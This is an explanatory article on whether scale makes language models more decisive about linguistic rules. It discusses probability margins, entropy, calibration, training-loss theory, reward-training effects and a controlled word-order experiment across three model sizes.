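# Does scale make language models more decisive about the rules they follow?

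## What decisiveness means and how it is measured

A language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word is. Developers train it on enormous quantities of writing, and it picks up regularities that nobody programmed into it, such as that English puts a number before an adjective, that Paris is the capital of France, and that people ought to keep promises. Researchers usually test for a regularity by counting how often a model gets it right, and larger models often get higher counts. These counts don't show how firmly a model follows a rule, meaning how wide a gap in probability it puts between what the rule allows and what it forbids. That gap can shrink even as a model goes from obeying the rule in 70% of test cases to obeying it in 90%.

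Decisiveness is how unevenly a model spreads its probability over the available options, whether or not the option it favours is right. Whether decisiveness grows with model size depends heavily on which quantity a researcher measures and how.

### Probabilities, size and training

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook on language models, use the opening "So long and thanks for" as their running example. In a toy vocabulary of four words, the network first computes a raw score (a logit) for each: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax turns the scores $u_i$ into probabilities:

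$$P(w_i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

That gives 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. Real models do the same over many thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log P(s) = \sum_t \log P(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Software generates text by drawing a token from the distribution, appending it to the text and repeating. Before the softmax, it can divide every logit by a number called the temperature. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 44% to 59%, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 95%. A temperature of 10 lowers it to 27%, almost level with the other words. The ranking of the four words never changes. Comparisons of two models' sampled answers should therefore use the same temperature,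 because otherwise a difference in temperature would look like a difference between the models.

Scale here means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, and model families range from under a billion to many trillions. Training data and compute (the arithmetic done during training) are separate, but developers seldom change one of the three alone. The best number of parameters and the best number of training tokens for a given amount of compute both grow roughly as the square root of that amount, so a larger model has often been trained on more text as well.

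A base model has only been through pretraining, which penalises it at every position by the negative log of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example instructions with good responses, pairs of responses from which raters chose one, and problems with checkable answers. Post-training does not require the model's probabilities to match how often things occur in text. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 open models and found that the instruction-tuned ones often put nearly all their probability on a single answer. A small base model and a large assistant therefore differ in at least two ways that could affect decisiveness, size and post-training.

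### Direction, margin and entropy

Take a test item with two ways to continue the same context $c$: $r$ follows the rule and $v$ violates it. Much of the literature rests on one subtraction:

$$\Delta = \log P(r \mid c) - \log P(v \mid c)$$

The direction is the sign of $\Delta$, which is positive when the model gives the rule-following option the higher probability. In this field, saying that a model "prefers" an option means only that it gives that option the higher probability. The margin, or preference strength, is the absolute value $|\Delta|$, the log-probability of the preferred option minus that of the alternative, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, report both the average of $\Delta$ and the share of items on which it is positive, for small models trained on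 text in which no noun had two modifiers.

Margins convert directly into probabilities. If the model had to choose between the two options and nothing else, it would pick the rule-following one with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to pairs such as "men and women" and "women and men" in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*.

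Suppose models A and B both assign a higher log probability to "two fluffy dogs" than to "fluffy two dogs", A by 0.5 nats and B by 3.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.5 nats | 3 nats |
| Odds on "two fluffy dogs" | 1.65 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Probability of the right order | 62% | 95% |
| Entropy | 0.66 nats | 0.19 nats |
| Score on a right-or-wrong test | correct | correct |

In a hundred draws, model A would produce "fluffy two dogs" about 38 times and model B about 5 times, but both would get the same score on a benchmark that records only which word order a model prefers.

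The entropy in the table measures spread, and it works for any number of options:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. For two options the maximum is 0.69 nats, so A is close to a coin toss. Entropy doesn't depend on which option is favored. A model that gave 95% to "fluffy two dogs" would have the same entropy and margin as B, even though it favored the other option.

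### Whether the strength is warranted

Neither margin nor entropy reveals whether a model ought to be that sure. Calibration does, by comparing confidence with accuracy over many answers:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. To put a number on the departures, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and average the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_b$ out of $N$. They call the result expected calibration error:

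$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Many papers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

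Both orders of "men and women" are good English, so rules of usage need a standard other than correctness. Yang and colleagues use frequency in large text collections. If writers choose one order nine times in ten, the warranted margin is $\log 9$, or 2.2 nats. The models they tested matched the direction of such preferences better than the strength. By the frequency standard, even Model B's preference for "two fluffy dogs" is too weak, because writers use "fluffy two dogs" less often than one time in twenty.

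Stated confidence is a number that the model writes on request, and how closely it follows the computed probabilities has to be measured. Zhang and colleagues had models rate their own answers from 0 to 10 and correlated the ratings with the probability of the chosen option. The item-level correlation averaged 0.135 across settings. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) offers a possible reason, having found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A trend in stated confidence across model sizes is therefore poor evidence of a trend in margins.

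### What the trend would look like

A graph of average margin against number of parameters rises if larger models are more decisive (sharpening), falls if they are less decisive (flattening), and stays level if size makes no difference. It may also be non-monotonic, rising over one range of sizes and falling over another. In that case, a comparison of just two models can show a rise, a fall or no change, depending on which sizes are compared.

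The same two models can show improvement, no change or flattening with scale, depending on which statistic is on the vertical axis. Suppose a small model gets seven of ten items right and three wrong, each by 2 nats, and a larger one gets nine right and one wrong, each by 1 nat. The share correct rises from 70% to 90%. The average of $\Delta$ is 0.8 nats for both models, because the small model's confident mistakes cancel part of its confident successes. The average margin, ignoring sign, halves from 2 nats to 1.

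Near 100%, a probability curve can also look flat while the margin in nats is still growing. An increase from 5 to 8 nats, for example, moves the probability only from 99.3% to 99.97%.

### Taking the measurements

The most direct method uses minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the feature under test, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The researcher runs both through the model, adds up the token log-probabilities for each sentence, and subtracts one total from the other. This doesn't require the model to understand a question, but it does require access to the probabilities, which companies increasingly withhold. Hu and Levy mention in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) that OpenAI ended one form of this access two days before a conference accepted their paper.

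There is decent evidence that the size of these differences is informative, as well as the sign. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, took 80 English sentences that people had already judged and built a matched partner for each. The less surprising a sentence was to the model relative to its partner, the more people tended to accept it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for two OpenAI models.

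Dentella and colleagues had earlier asked language models outright whether each of the same sentences was grammatical, and concluded from the replies that the models could not tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. On minimal pairs, however, the models scored at or near the maximum, except on clauses nested inside one another, where people did no better than chance either.

A forced choice sits between these two methods. The researcher puts both options in the prompt, labels them 1 and 2, and compares the probabilities the model gives to each label as its reply. This works for options that a minimal pair can't capture, such as two courses of action. But the margin is now between labels given in answer to a question, and a model may handle the question badly. Hu and Levy compared direct measurement with three styles of prompting in six models. Direct measurement generally did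 as well or better, and agreement between the methods weakened as the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, argue that such extra demands hide more of what small models can do. If measured decisiveness rises with size under forced choice, part of the rise may therefore come from larger models being better at forced choices.

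Open questions have no fixed list of options, so researchers estimate confidence by sampling answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) draws many answers at temperature 1, uses another model to group those that mean the same ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and takes the largest group's share as the confidence. Sampling also works when the probabilities are hidden, but it measures confidence less precisely. With five draws, there is a nearly 80% chance that Model B would give the right order every time and look certain.

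Even when the method and the answer stay the same, the measurement depends on the surrounding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, fixed the answers of five open models on four sets of questions and recomputed their probability in different contexts. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. Few effects of model size are likely to be that large, so a comparison across sizes is of little use unless the prompt stays the same.

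### Why probability is not grammaticality

A sentence can be grammatical but very improbable, as Noam Chomsky showed in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Yet minimal pairs seem to rely on grammatical sentences being probable. Some linguists go further and argue that if probability revealed grammatical knowledge, there would be a probability threshold with grammatical sentences above it and ungrammatical ones below.

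Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answer with a model of how text comes about. A writer has a message $m$ and either words it grammatically ($g = 1$) or makes an error ($g = 0$). The probability of a string is then

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

They assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording, that errors occur with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and that a faulty sentence stays close to the correct one. If $K$ is the number of different errors a writer could make at a given step, a grammatical sentence $s$ and a partner $s'$ with a single error have approximately these probabilities:

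$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m), \qquad \log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log\frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

Subtracting cancels the contribution of the message and leaves a margin of about $\log(K/\varepsilon)$, which depends on how rare errors are. With ten possible errors ($K = 10$) and an error rate of one in a hundred ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), the margin would be about 6.9 nats.

When the two sentences in a pair convey different messages, the probabilities of those messages don't cancel out of the margin. GPT-2, an early and small model, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon. Likewise, "He went to the store herself" may be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself", since messages about a man are far more common than messages about someone named Cordelia. A low or negative margin on a badly matched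 pair can therefore reflect how common the topic is more than how decisively the model follows the rule.

Hu and colleagues derive three predictions and test them on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The first is that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should be correlated, because the sentences share a message. The correlation is strong, and it generally weakens as the sentences differ more in meaning. The second is that the difference in probability within a pair should track the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences. It does in both languages, although the expected weakening for pairs less close in meaning appears only in the English data. The third is that no probability threshold should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well when all the sentences are pooled, so the theory predicts the overlap that critics cite as a failure.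 Across five ways of scoring, the chance that a random grammatical sentence outranks a random ungrammatical one never exceeds 75%, whereas the same models pick the right member of a matched pair about 80% of the time.

The margin is still only an indirect measure of how a model represents a rule. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports results from probes, which are small classifiers fitted to a model's internal activations. The probes separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than string probability does, and their scores correlate only moderately with it. So a model's internal representation of a rule could change with size even if the margin stayed flat.

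Hu and colleagues reason that better language models should have a lower $\varepsilon$, which would widen the margins. They did not set out to test this, and their two English models differ greatly in training text as well as in size (124 million and 70 billion parameters). Their framework also implies a limit to the widening, because writers make mistakes and a model that matched its training text perfectly would reproduce that text's error rate.

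## What training theory predicts

Pretraining has a single objective, to lower the average penalty on the next token. We can use this objective to work out the margin a model should have on a given rule if it fits its training text well. The margin depends on whether writers always follow the rule, sometimes follow it, or never write anything that would test it. Training with rewards has a different objective and leads to different margins.

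### What the loss consists of

Suppose that after a context $x$ the next token in real text has the distribution $p_x$, and the model's distribution is $q_x$. The average penalty, or loss, splits exactly into two terms:

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_x\, H(p_x) + \mathbb{E}_x\, \text{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q_x)$$

A language model's expected cross-entropy loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of the text itself, which is above zero because writers could often have continued in more than one way. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_y p_x(y) \log \frac{p_x(y)}{q_x(y)}$, where $p_x(y)$ is the true probability that $y$ follows the text $x$ and $q_x(y)$ is the model's probability. It is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) calls the first term irreducible loss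 and the second reducible loss.

Scale can lower only the reducible part of the loss, and it doesn't always do so. In the scaling law of *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), reducible loss depends on whichever is scarcer, parameters or data, so adding parameters doesn't help a model that is short of data. When developers increase both, the gains follow a regular pattern. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted curves to 77 checkpoints of public models and found that reducible loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, with exponents between 0.19 and 0.31 depending on the model family. With those exponents, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces reducible loss by 36% to 51%.

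The loss of the leading models is still falling too. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The test text stayed the same, and so did its entropy, so the whole decline is in the divergence. But successive models differ in more than their number of parameters, so this doesn't isolate the effect of size.

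*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that researchers can't tell from the total loss how much of it is divergence, because nobody knows the exact entropy of human writing. Divergence is easier to measure for a single rule, since a researcher can count how often writers follow it and compare that share with the model's probability of following it.

### Rules without exceptions and variable habits

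Take a place in the text where only two options are possible, $r$ and $v$. Writers choose $r$ with probability $p$, and the model gives it probability $q$. In terms of the signed difference $\Delta = \log \frac{q}{1-q}$, the loss at that place and its slope are

$$\ell(\Delta) = \log(1 + e^{\Delta}) - p\,\Delta, \qquad \frac{d\ell}{d\Delta} = q - p$$

Training raises $\Delta$ when the model gives $r$ less probability than writers do and lowers it when the model gives $r$ more, because these changes reduce the loss.

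If writers never break the rule, $p$ is 1 and the slope is negative for every finite $\Delta$. No finite margin minimizes the loss, so a better model should always be sharper. But the returns diminish quickly. Raising the model's probability of following the rule from 85% to 99% widens the margin from 1.73 to 4.60 nats and cuts the loss from 0.163 to 0.010. Raising it to 99.9% adds another 2.3 nats of margin but lowers the loss by only 0.009. If writers break the rule once per thousand uses, the best margin is finite, at 6.9 nats.

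A variable habit has a finite best margin, and a model can miss it on either side. Suppose writers use one form 70% of the time and another form 30% of the time:

| Model's probability for the common form | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 nats | 0.693 |
| 85% | 1.73 nats | 0.683 |
| 70% | 0.85 nats | 0.611 |

The model at 70% is ideal, and its loss of 0.611 is the entropy of the habit. A model that moves from 85% to 70% improves even though its margin halves. If the three rows were sizes of one model family, from small to large, the loss would fall at every step while the margin rose and then fell. A non-monotonic trend therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training went wrong.

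A small model might give 85% to a form that writers use 70% of the time because it can't tell the habit from a rule. Suppose half of the contexts follow an exceptionless rule and the other half follow a 70% habit. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds of context does best by giving the form 85% in all of them. A larger model that can distinguish them moves towards 100% where the rule applies and 70% where the habit does, so it becomes more decisive about the rule and less decisive about the habit.

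On average, this larger model is more decisive. Its mean entropy falls from 0.423 nats towards 0.305, even though its entropy on the habit rises. The result generalises: Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that the loss of a fully calibrated model equals the mean entropy of its own predictions,

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_x\, H(q_x)$$

If a family of base models stays calibrated while its loss falls, its average decisiveness over all text must rise. Its decisiveness about any particular habit could still rise, fall or stay the same.

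A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better margins, because loss is an average over all text and any one habit hardly affects it. If a model gives an option 85% probability when its true frequency is 70%, that adds 0.072 nats to the loss each time the choice comes up. If the choice comes up once in 10,000 tokens, the average loss rises by only about 0.000007 nats per token, so a larger model could easily have a lower loss overall and a worse margin on this habit. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) gives another reason for caution, as it divides the loss into three components and finds that only one of them scales.

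If the training text determines a margin, models trained on it from different random starting points should agree. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the divergence between such models. The larger models drifted apart and then grew more alike again late in training, while the smaller ones did not reconverge. Models agreed more on frequent tokens and function words such as "the" than on rare tokens and content words. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because a common choice contributes more to the loss than a rare one.

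Agreement between runs doesn't prove that they match the text, however, since they could all make the same mistake. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues separate shared error from disagreement by pooling the predictions of several models. In the public model families with several random seeds, a tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement by 27% to 37% and the error that survived pooling by 42% to 53%, so disagreement makes up a growing share of the remaining error. A study with only one model at each size can therefore mistake random variation between runs for an effect of scale, even among large models.

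### Rules that the text never tests

The discussion so far assumes that every choice appears in the training text. If a context makes up a fraction $f$ of that text, it contributes $f(q - p)$ to the slope of the total loss. When $f$ is zero, the contribution is zero for every value of $q$, so loss on the text doesn't determine the margin. Instead, the margin comes from the model's inductive bias, the tendency of a network's design and training procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

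Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Position* with an artificial language. Every string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb", so it follows two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. They trained a transformer (the standard design for language models) on these strings, then gave it prompts that already broke the second rule, such as "abaa". No training string begins that way, so the data don't determine how to continue. They checked how often the model's continuation still made the numbers of a's and b's match.

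The trained model kept the numbers equal 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 random seeds, compared with zero for an untrained network. Reizinger and colleagues also trained two versions with an extra loss term, one using helpful examples and the other poisoned ones. All three versions reached the same minimal loss on ordinary strings but kept the numbers equal at widely different rates. The researchers conclude that the 43.7% comes from inductive bias. The language is tiny, but the mathematical point doesn't depend on its size.

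The same problem can arise when a context is very rare but not completely absent. Reizinger and colleagues also consider in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They prove that, for each distribution in a certain class of text distributions, another distribution lacks this ability but differs from the first by an arbitrarily small divergence, provided the prompts are long enough. Even an almost perfect loss is therefore a poor guide to what a model will do in very rare contexts.

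Training data can teach a model to avoid a form that never appears in it. English speakers say that a magician "made the rabbit disappear" and hardly ever that he "disappeared the rabbit". *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reviews a linguistic theory of how people learn this from examples alone, called statistical preemption. According to this theory, speakers come to avoid one form because they keep meeting a competitor where that form would have fitted. If a context is common and one option never appears in it, the pattern is an ordinary rule without exceptions, and the loss penalises any probability that the model gives to the missing form.

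But generalisation from similar constructions can work in the opposite direction. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) describes models trained on CHILDES, a collection of conversations with children, with and without sentences like "made the rabbit disappear", which should count as evidence against forms like "disappeared the rabbit". Models trained without those sentences assigned such forms a lower probability, although removing the evidence against them should have raised it. The proposed explanation is that "made the rabbit disappear" teaches a model that the two constructions are alike, and so makes "disappeared the rabbit" more likely.

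The theory doesn't predict whether size strengthens or weakens a model's preference between rules that the training text doesn't test. A larger network might have a stronger bias towards the simple rule, a weaker one or a different one, and its loss on ordinary text would not reveal which. For example, no noun in the training text of Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld's models had two modifiers, so the theory can't predict how scale would affect their handling of "two fluffy dogs". Only experiments can show how margins on such phrases change with scale.

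### The argument that base models leave no easy gains

The claim that a falling loss makes a calibrated model more decisive on average applies to base models only if they are calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of why base models should be calibrated even at the level of whole answers, although the models aren't trained for calibration at that level.

Suppose that on questions where a model gives its leading answer 70% probability, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the leading answer's probability to 60% on those questions, and scaling the others up in proportion, would reduce the loss on them by 0.023 nats without any new knowledge of the subject. If training makes every simple improvement like this, the model can't be miscalibrated in this way.

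The argument has three steps, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first is a theorem that a model is perfectly calibrated in its leading answers if and only if no repair lowers its loss, where a repair is any rule that adjusts the leading answer's probability according to how high it already is. The proof averages the same slope as before, $q - p$, over all questions with a given confidence. This average equals confidence minus accuracy, which is zero at every confidence level exactly when the model is calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated if and only if no such repair lowers its loss by much. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) had already shown, for yes-or-no predictions, that the amount by which simple corrections can lower the loss gives upper and lower bounds on the calibration error.

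The next step is to assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Theory only partly supports this assumption. Minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks provably rules out any gain from repairs that small networks can represent, but real training doesn't search a whole family of networks for the best one. It also matters when training stops. Developers of language models usually stop before the loss on held-out text rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often train past that point, which Nakkiran and colleagues think explains why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

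Some direct evidence supports the assumption at the level of single tokens. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried recalibrating 45 public checkpoints after training, and the correction never reduced the loss on held-out text by as much as 0.34%, so training had left almost no easy gains of this kind.

The last step is to identify which repairs are easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, it must adjust its choice of first word. This requires an estimate, before it has written anything, of how likely it is to end up at "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such estimates are available throughout the answer, a small circuit can turn the original token probabilities into the repaired ones. The repair is then easy to represent, but it is only a conjecture that it is also easy to learn. The argument as a whole is also a conjecture.

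The argument requires training on next-token loss, questions that resemble the training text, and a model that can predict the distribution of its own answers, but it does not require a particular model size. A small model that knows few capitals can meet these conditions by spreading its probability across many answers. The predictions therefore have, in the paper's words, "no explicit dependency on model scale or capability". Size could still matter indirectly if very small models are worse at predicting their own answers. A model with half a billion parameters did have trouble with this when it had to answer in full sentences.

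On this theory, larger base models become more confident because they are right more often, and only to that extent. If a small calibrated model is right on 40% of a set of questions and a large calibrated model is right on 80%, their average confidence in the leading answer must be 40% and 80% respectively.

### What reward training adds

Reward training scores whole responses and raises the probability of those that score well. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model, with a coefficient $\beta$ that sets its strength. With two options that earn rewards $R_r$ and $R_v$, training maximises

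$$q\,R_r + (1-q)\,R_v - \beta\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, q_0)$$

where $q_0$ is the base model's probability for $r$. As *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives, the slope of the two-option divergence with respect to $q$ is simply the current log-odds minus the base model's, $\Delta - \Delta_0$. At the best $q$, the gain in reward from a little more probability on $r$ equals the extra penalty, so $R_r - R_v = \beta(\Delta - \Delta_0)$ and

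$$\Delta = \Delta_0 + \frac{R_r - R_v}{\beta}$$

For any number of responses $y$, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the corresponding optimum, in which $\pi_0$ is the base model's distribution:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory and identifies it as the Boltzmann distribution from statistical physics.

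Suppose the base model has learned the exact ratio for the form that writers use 70% of the time. If that form earns one point more reward than its rival and $\beta$ is 0.25, the margin rises by 4 nats, from 0.85 to 4.85, and the probability rises from 70% to about 99%. With the same advantage, a form that writers use only 30% of the time would reach 96%, so reward can reverse a preference as well as strengthen it.

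The result is very sensitive to $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 1, the 70% habit would reach only 86%. With $\beta$ at 0.04, the margin would be almost 26 nats, or odds of more than a hundred billion to one, even though *PrAg-PO* (2026) treats 0.04 as a strong penalty. In its experiments, a penalty of that strength delayed training collapse but substantially lowered accuracy. The calculated odds describe the theoretical optimum, and a real run can stop well short of it.

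When two responses earn the same reward, the added term is zero, so the ratio of their probabilities should stay the same as in the base model, but in practice it often changes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers training in which every valid answer earns the same reward. The ideal result would be the base model with the invalid answers filtered out, but a network may be unable to represent that distribution. With a small $\beta$, training then tends towards a policy that puts nearly all its probability on a few valid answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this concentration to the goal of maximising expected reward itself, and argues that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. So a post-trained model may be very decisive between two options that its graders considered equally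 good.

The theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues requires next-token loss, so their argument covers post-training on example responses but gives no reason to expect a model to be calibrated after training for reward.

### Why size and post-training are hard to separate

For a post-trained model of size $N$, the idealised margin is the sum of two parts, each of which can change from one size to the next:

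$$\Delta(N) = \Delta_{\text{base}}(N) + \frac{R_r(N) - R_v(N)}{\beta(N)}$$

Suppose that scale improves a base model's grasp of the 70% habit, and that the developer also trains the larger model harder for reward:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Base margin | 1.73 nats (85%) | 0.85 nats (70%) |
| Added by reward | 1 nat | 4 nats |
| Final margin | 2.73 nats (94%) | 4.85 nats (99%) |

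Someone who tested only the finished assistants would conclude that larger models are more decisive, although pretraining at the larger size made this one less decisive. Giving both models identical reward training would not entirely solve this. If both gained 4 nats, they would end at 99.7% and 99.2%. The difference in margin would not change, but the gap in probability would shrink from 15 percentage points to half a point, too small to notice in sampled answers.

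Post-training varies independently of pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open reasoning models whose base models had equal loss. He estimated that their scores on a general capability index still rose over time, about half as fast as those of the best open models. Advances outside pretraining, mainly in post-training, are a likely cause. A newer, larger assistant may therefore differ from an older, smaller one at least as much in its reward training as in its size.

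Post-trained models can respond differently to the same inconsistent pattern. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) gave two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, examples from an invented language in which a regular marker, "-ka", competed with exceptions. The examples were in a prompt, not in the training data. When "-ka" made up 59% of them, o3-mini used it 57% of the time and GPT-4o only 5%. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model, and even if it had, this comparison couldn't separate the effect of size from that of post-training.

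Base models avoid the confound if their training data is comparable. Where a developer has released both a base model and an assistant at each size, a researcher can also subtract the base model's margin from the assistant's to find how much post-training added at that size.

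## Controlled training at several sizes

Researchers can separate the effect of size from the effects of data and post-training by training models of several sizes from scratch on the same text. This is expensive, so the models are small, but the researchers know exactly what text went into them. They can even delete every example of a rule and see how models of each size behave without those examples. Theory does not predict the effect of scale in that case.

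### The word-order experiment

English speakers put demonstratives before numerals and numerals before adjectives, as in "these two fluffy dogs". Linguists call this order scope-homomorphic because it mirrors how the meaning builds up. "Fluffy" narrows the kind of dog, "two" gives the number of fluffy dogs, and "these" specifies which two. In one sample of 576 languages, 472 had scope-homomorphic orders. People also favour these orders in invented languages, even when they have only seen one modifier at a time. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld wanted to know whether a language model trained on text with no more than one modifier per noun would favour them too.

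They took sentences from English Wikipedia and used a parser to find every noun phrase with more than one kind of modifier. They rewrote these phrases to keep only one modifier, turning a sentence about "two fluffy dogs" into one about "two dogs" and another about "fluffy dogs". About 2.5% of the sentences needed rewriting. They trained models of 52, 110 and 350 million parameters on the resulting corpus of roughly 100 million tokens, five of each size with different random seeds. Training ran for 40 passes over the text, and they kept the version of each model with the lowest loss on held-out text.

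The test consisted of 150 minimal pairs, 50 for each combination of two modifier types. Each pair has a value $\Delta$, which is positive when the model prefers the normal order to the swapped one.

| | 52M | 110M | 350M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average $\Delta$, all pairs (nats) | 1.12 | 1.11 | 0.87 |
| Normal order preferred, all pairs | 76.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| Average $\Delta$, demonstrative and numeral (nats) | 2.07 | 2.12 | 1.51 |
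| Normal order preferred, demonstrative and numeral | 94% | 94% | 80% |
| Perplexity on test text | 86.95 | 87.56 | 88.46 |

Models of all three sizes preferred the normal order, although their training data contained no phrases that showed it. The preference was strongest in phrases with a demonstrative and a numeral ("these two dogs") and weakest in phrases with a demonstrative and an adjective ("these fluffy dogs"), where people typically show their strongest preference.

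### Is the effect of size negligible?

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld found no statistically significant overall differences between sizes. In a regression on all the pairs, the coefficient for size was only −0.002, whereas switching from demonstrative-numeral pairs to demonstrative-adjective pairs lowered $\Delta$ by 1.747.

But these two coefficients have different units. The second describes a switch from one type of phrase to another, and the first describes one unit of size. The fitted values indicate that the unit is a million parameters. For demonstrative-numeral pairs, with $N$ in millions, the regression line is

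$$\hat\Delta = 2.255 - 0.002\,N$$

which gives 2.15, 2.04 and 1.56 nats for the three sizes, close to the observed 2.07, 2.12 and 1.51. An ordinary straight-line fit to those three averages has an intercept of 2.25 and a slope of −0.0021, almost exactly the published figures.

Increasing model size from 52 million to 350 million parameters therefore lowers the fitted preference by about 0.6 nats, more than a quarter of its value in the smallest model. The observed odds favoring "these two dogs" over "two these dogs" fall from about 8:1 to 4.5:1.

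Demonstratives with numerals account for roughly three quarters of the total decline. Each combination supplied a third of the pairs, so the overall averages imply that the other two combinations together averaged about 0.65, 0.6 and 0.55 nats.

The evidence for a decline is limited. The whole drop occurs between the second and third sizes, and the earlier rise, from 2.07 to 2.12, is too small to establish a non-monotonic trend. The regression slope has a p-value below 0.001, but the 750 measurements come from only 50 phrases and 15 trained networks. Results can differ considerably between random seeds, and there are only five networks per size. The experiment provides no evidence that larger models are more decisive about modifier order, and some evidence that they are less decisive where the preference is strong.

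### Larger models that were worse at predicting text

The last row of the table is a bigger problem than the statistics. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better, and here it rose with model size. The loss increased by only 0.017 nats per token, but it is supposed to fall as models get larger.

Overfitting is the likely cause. A model that sees the same text many times starts to memorise it, and predicts new text less well as a result. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on repeated data, and found that larger ones overfit faster. The simplest version of their scaling law adds a penalty to the expected loss:

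$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $U$ the number of unique tokens, $R$ the number of passes after the first, and $P$ a constant fitted to the data. For the same text and the same number of passes, the penalty for a 350M model is almost seven times that for a 52M model. Keeping the best version of each model, as Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld did, limits the effect of this penalty but doesn't give the larger network more text to learn from.

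A standard remedy is weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. Lovelace and colleagues found that a strong setting reduced the penalty by about 70%. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes runs that repeated 100 million unique tokens ten times. The word-order experiment used the same number of unique tokens. Increasing model size at a fixed weight decay led to overfitting, and retuning the weight decay at every size reduced the overfitting. The word-order models all had the same training settings.

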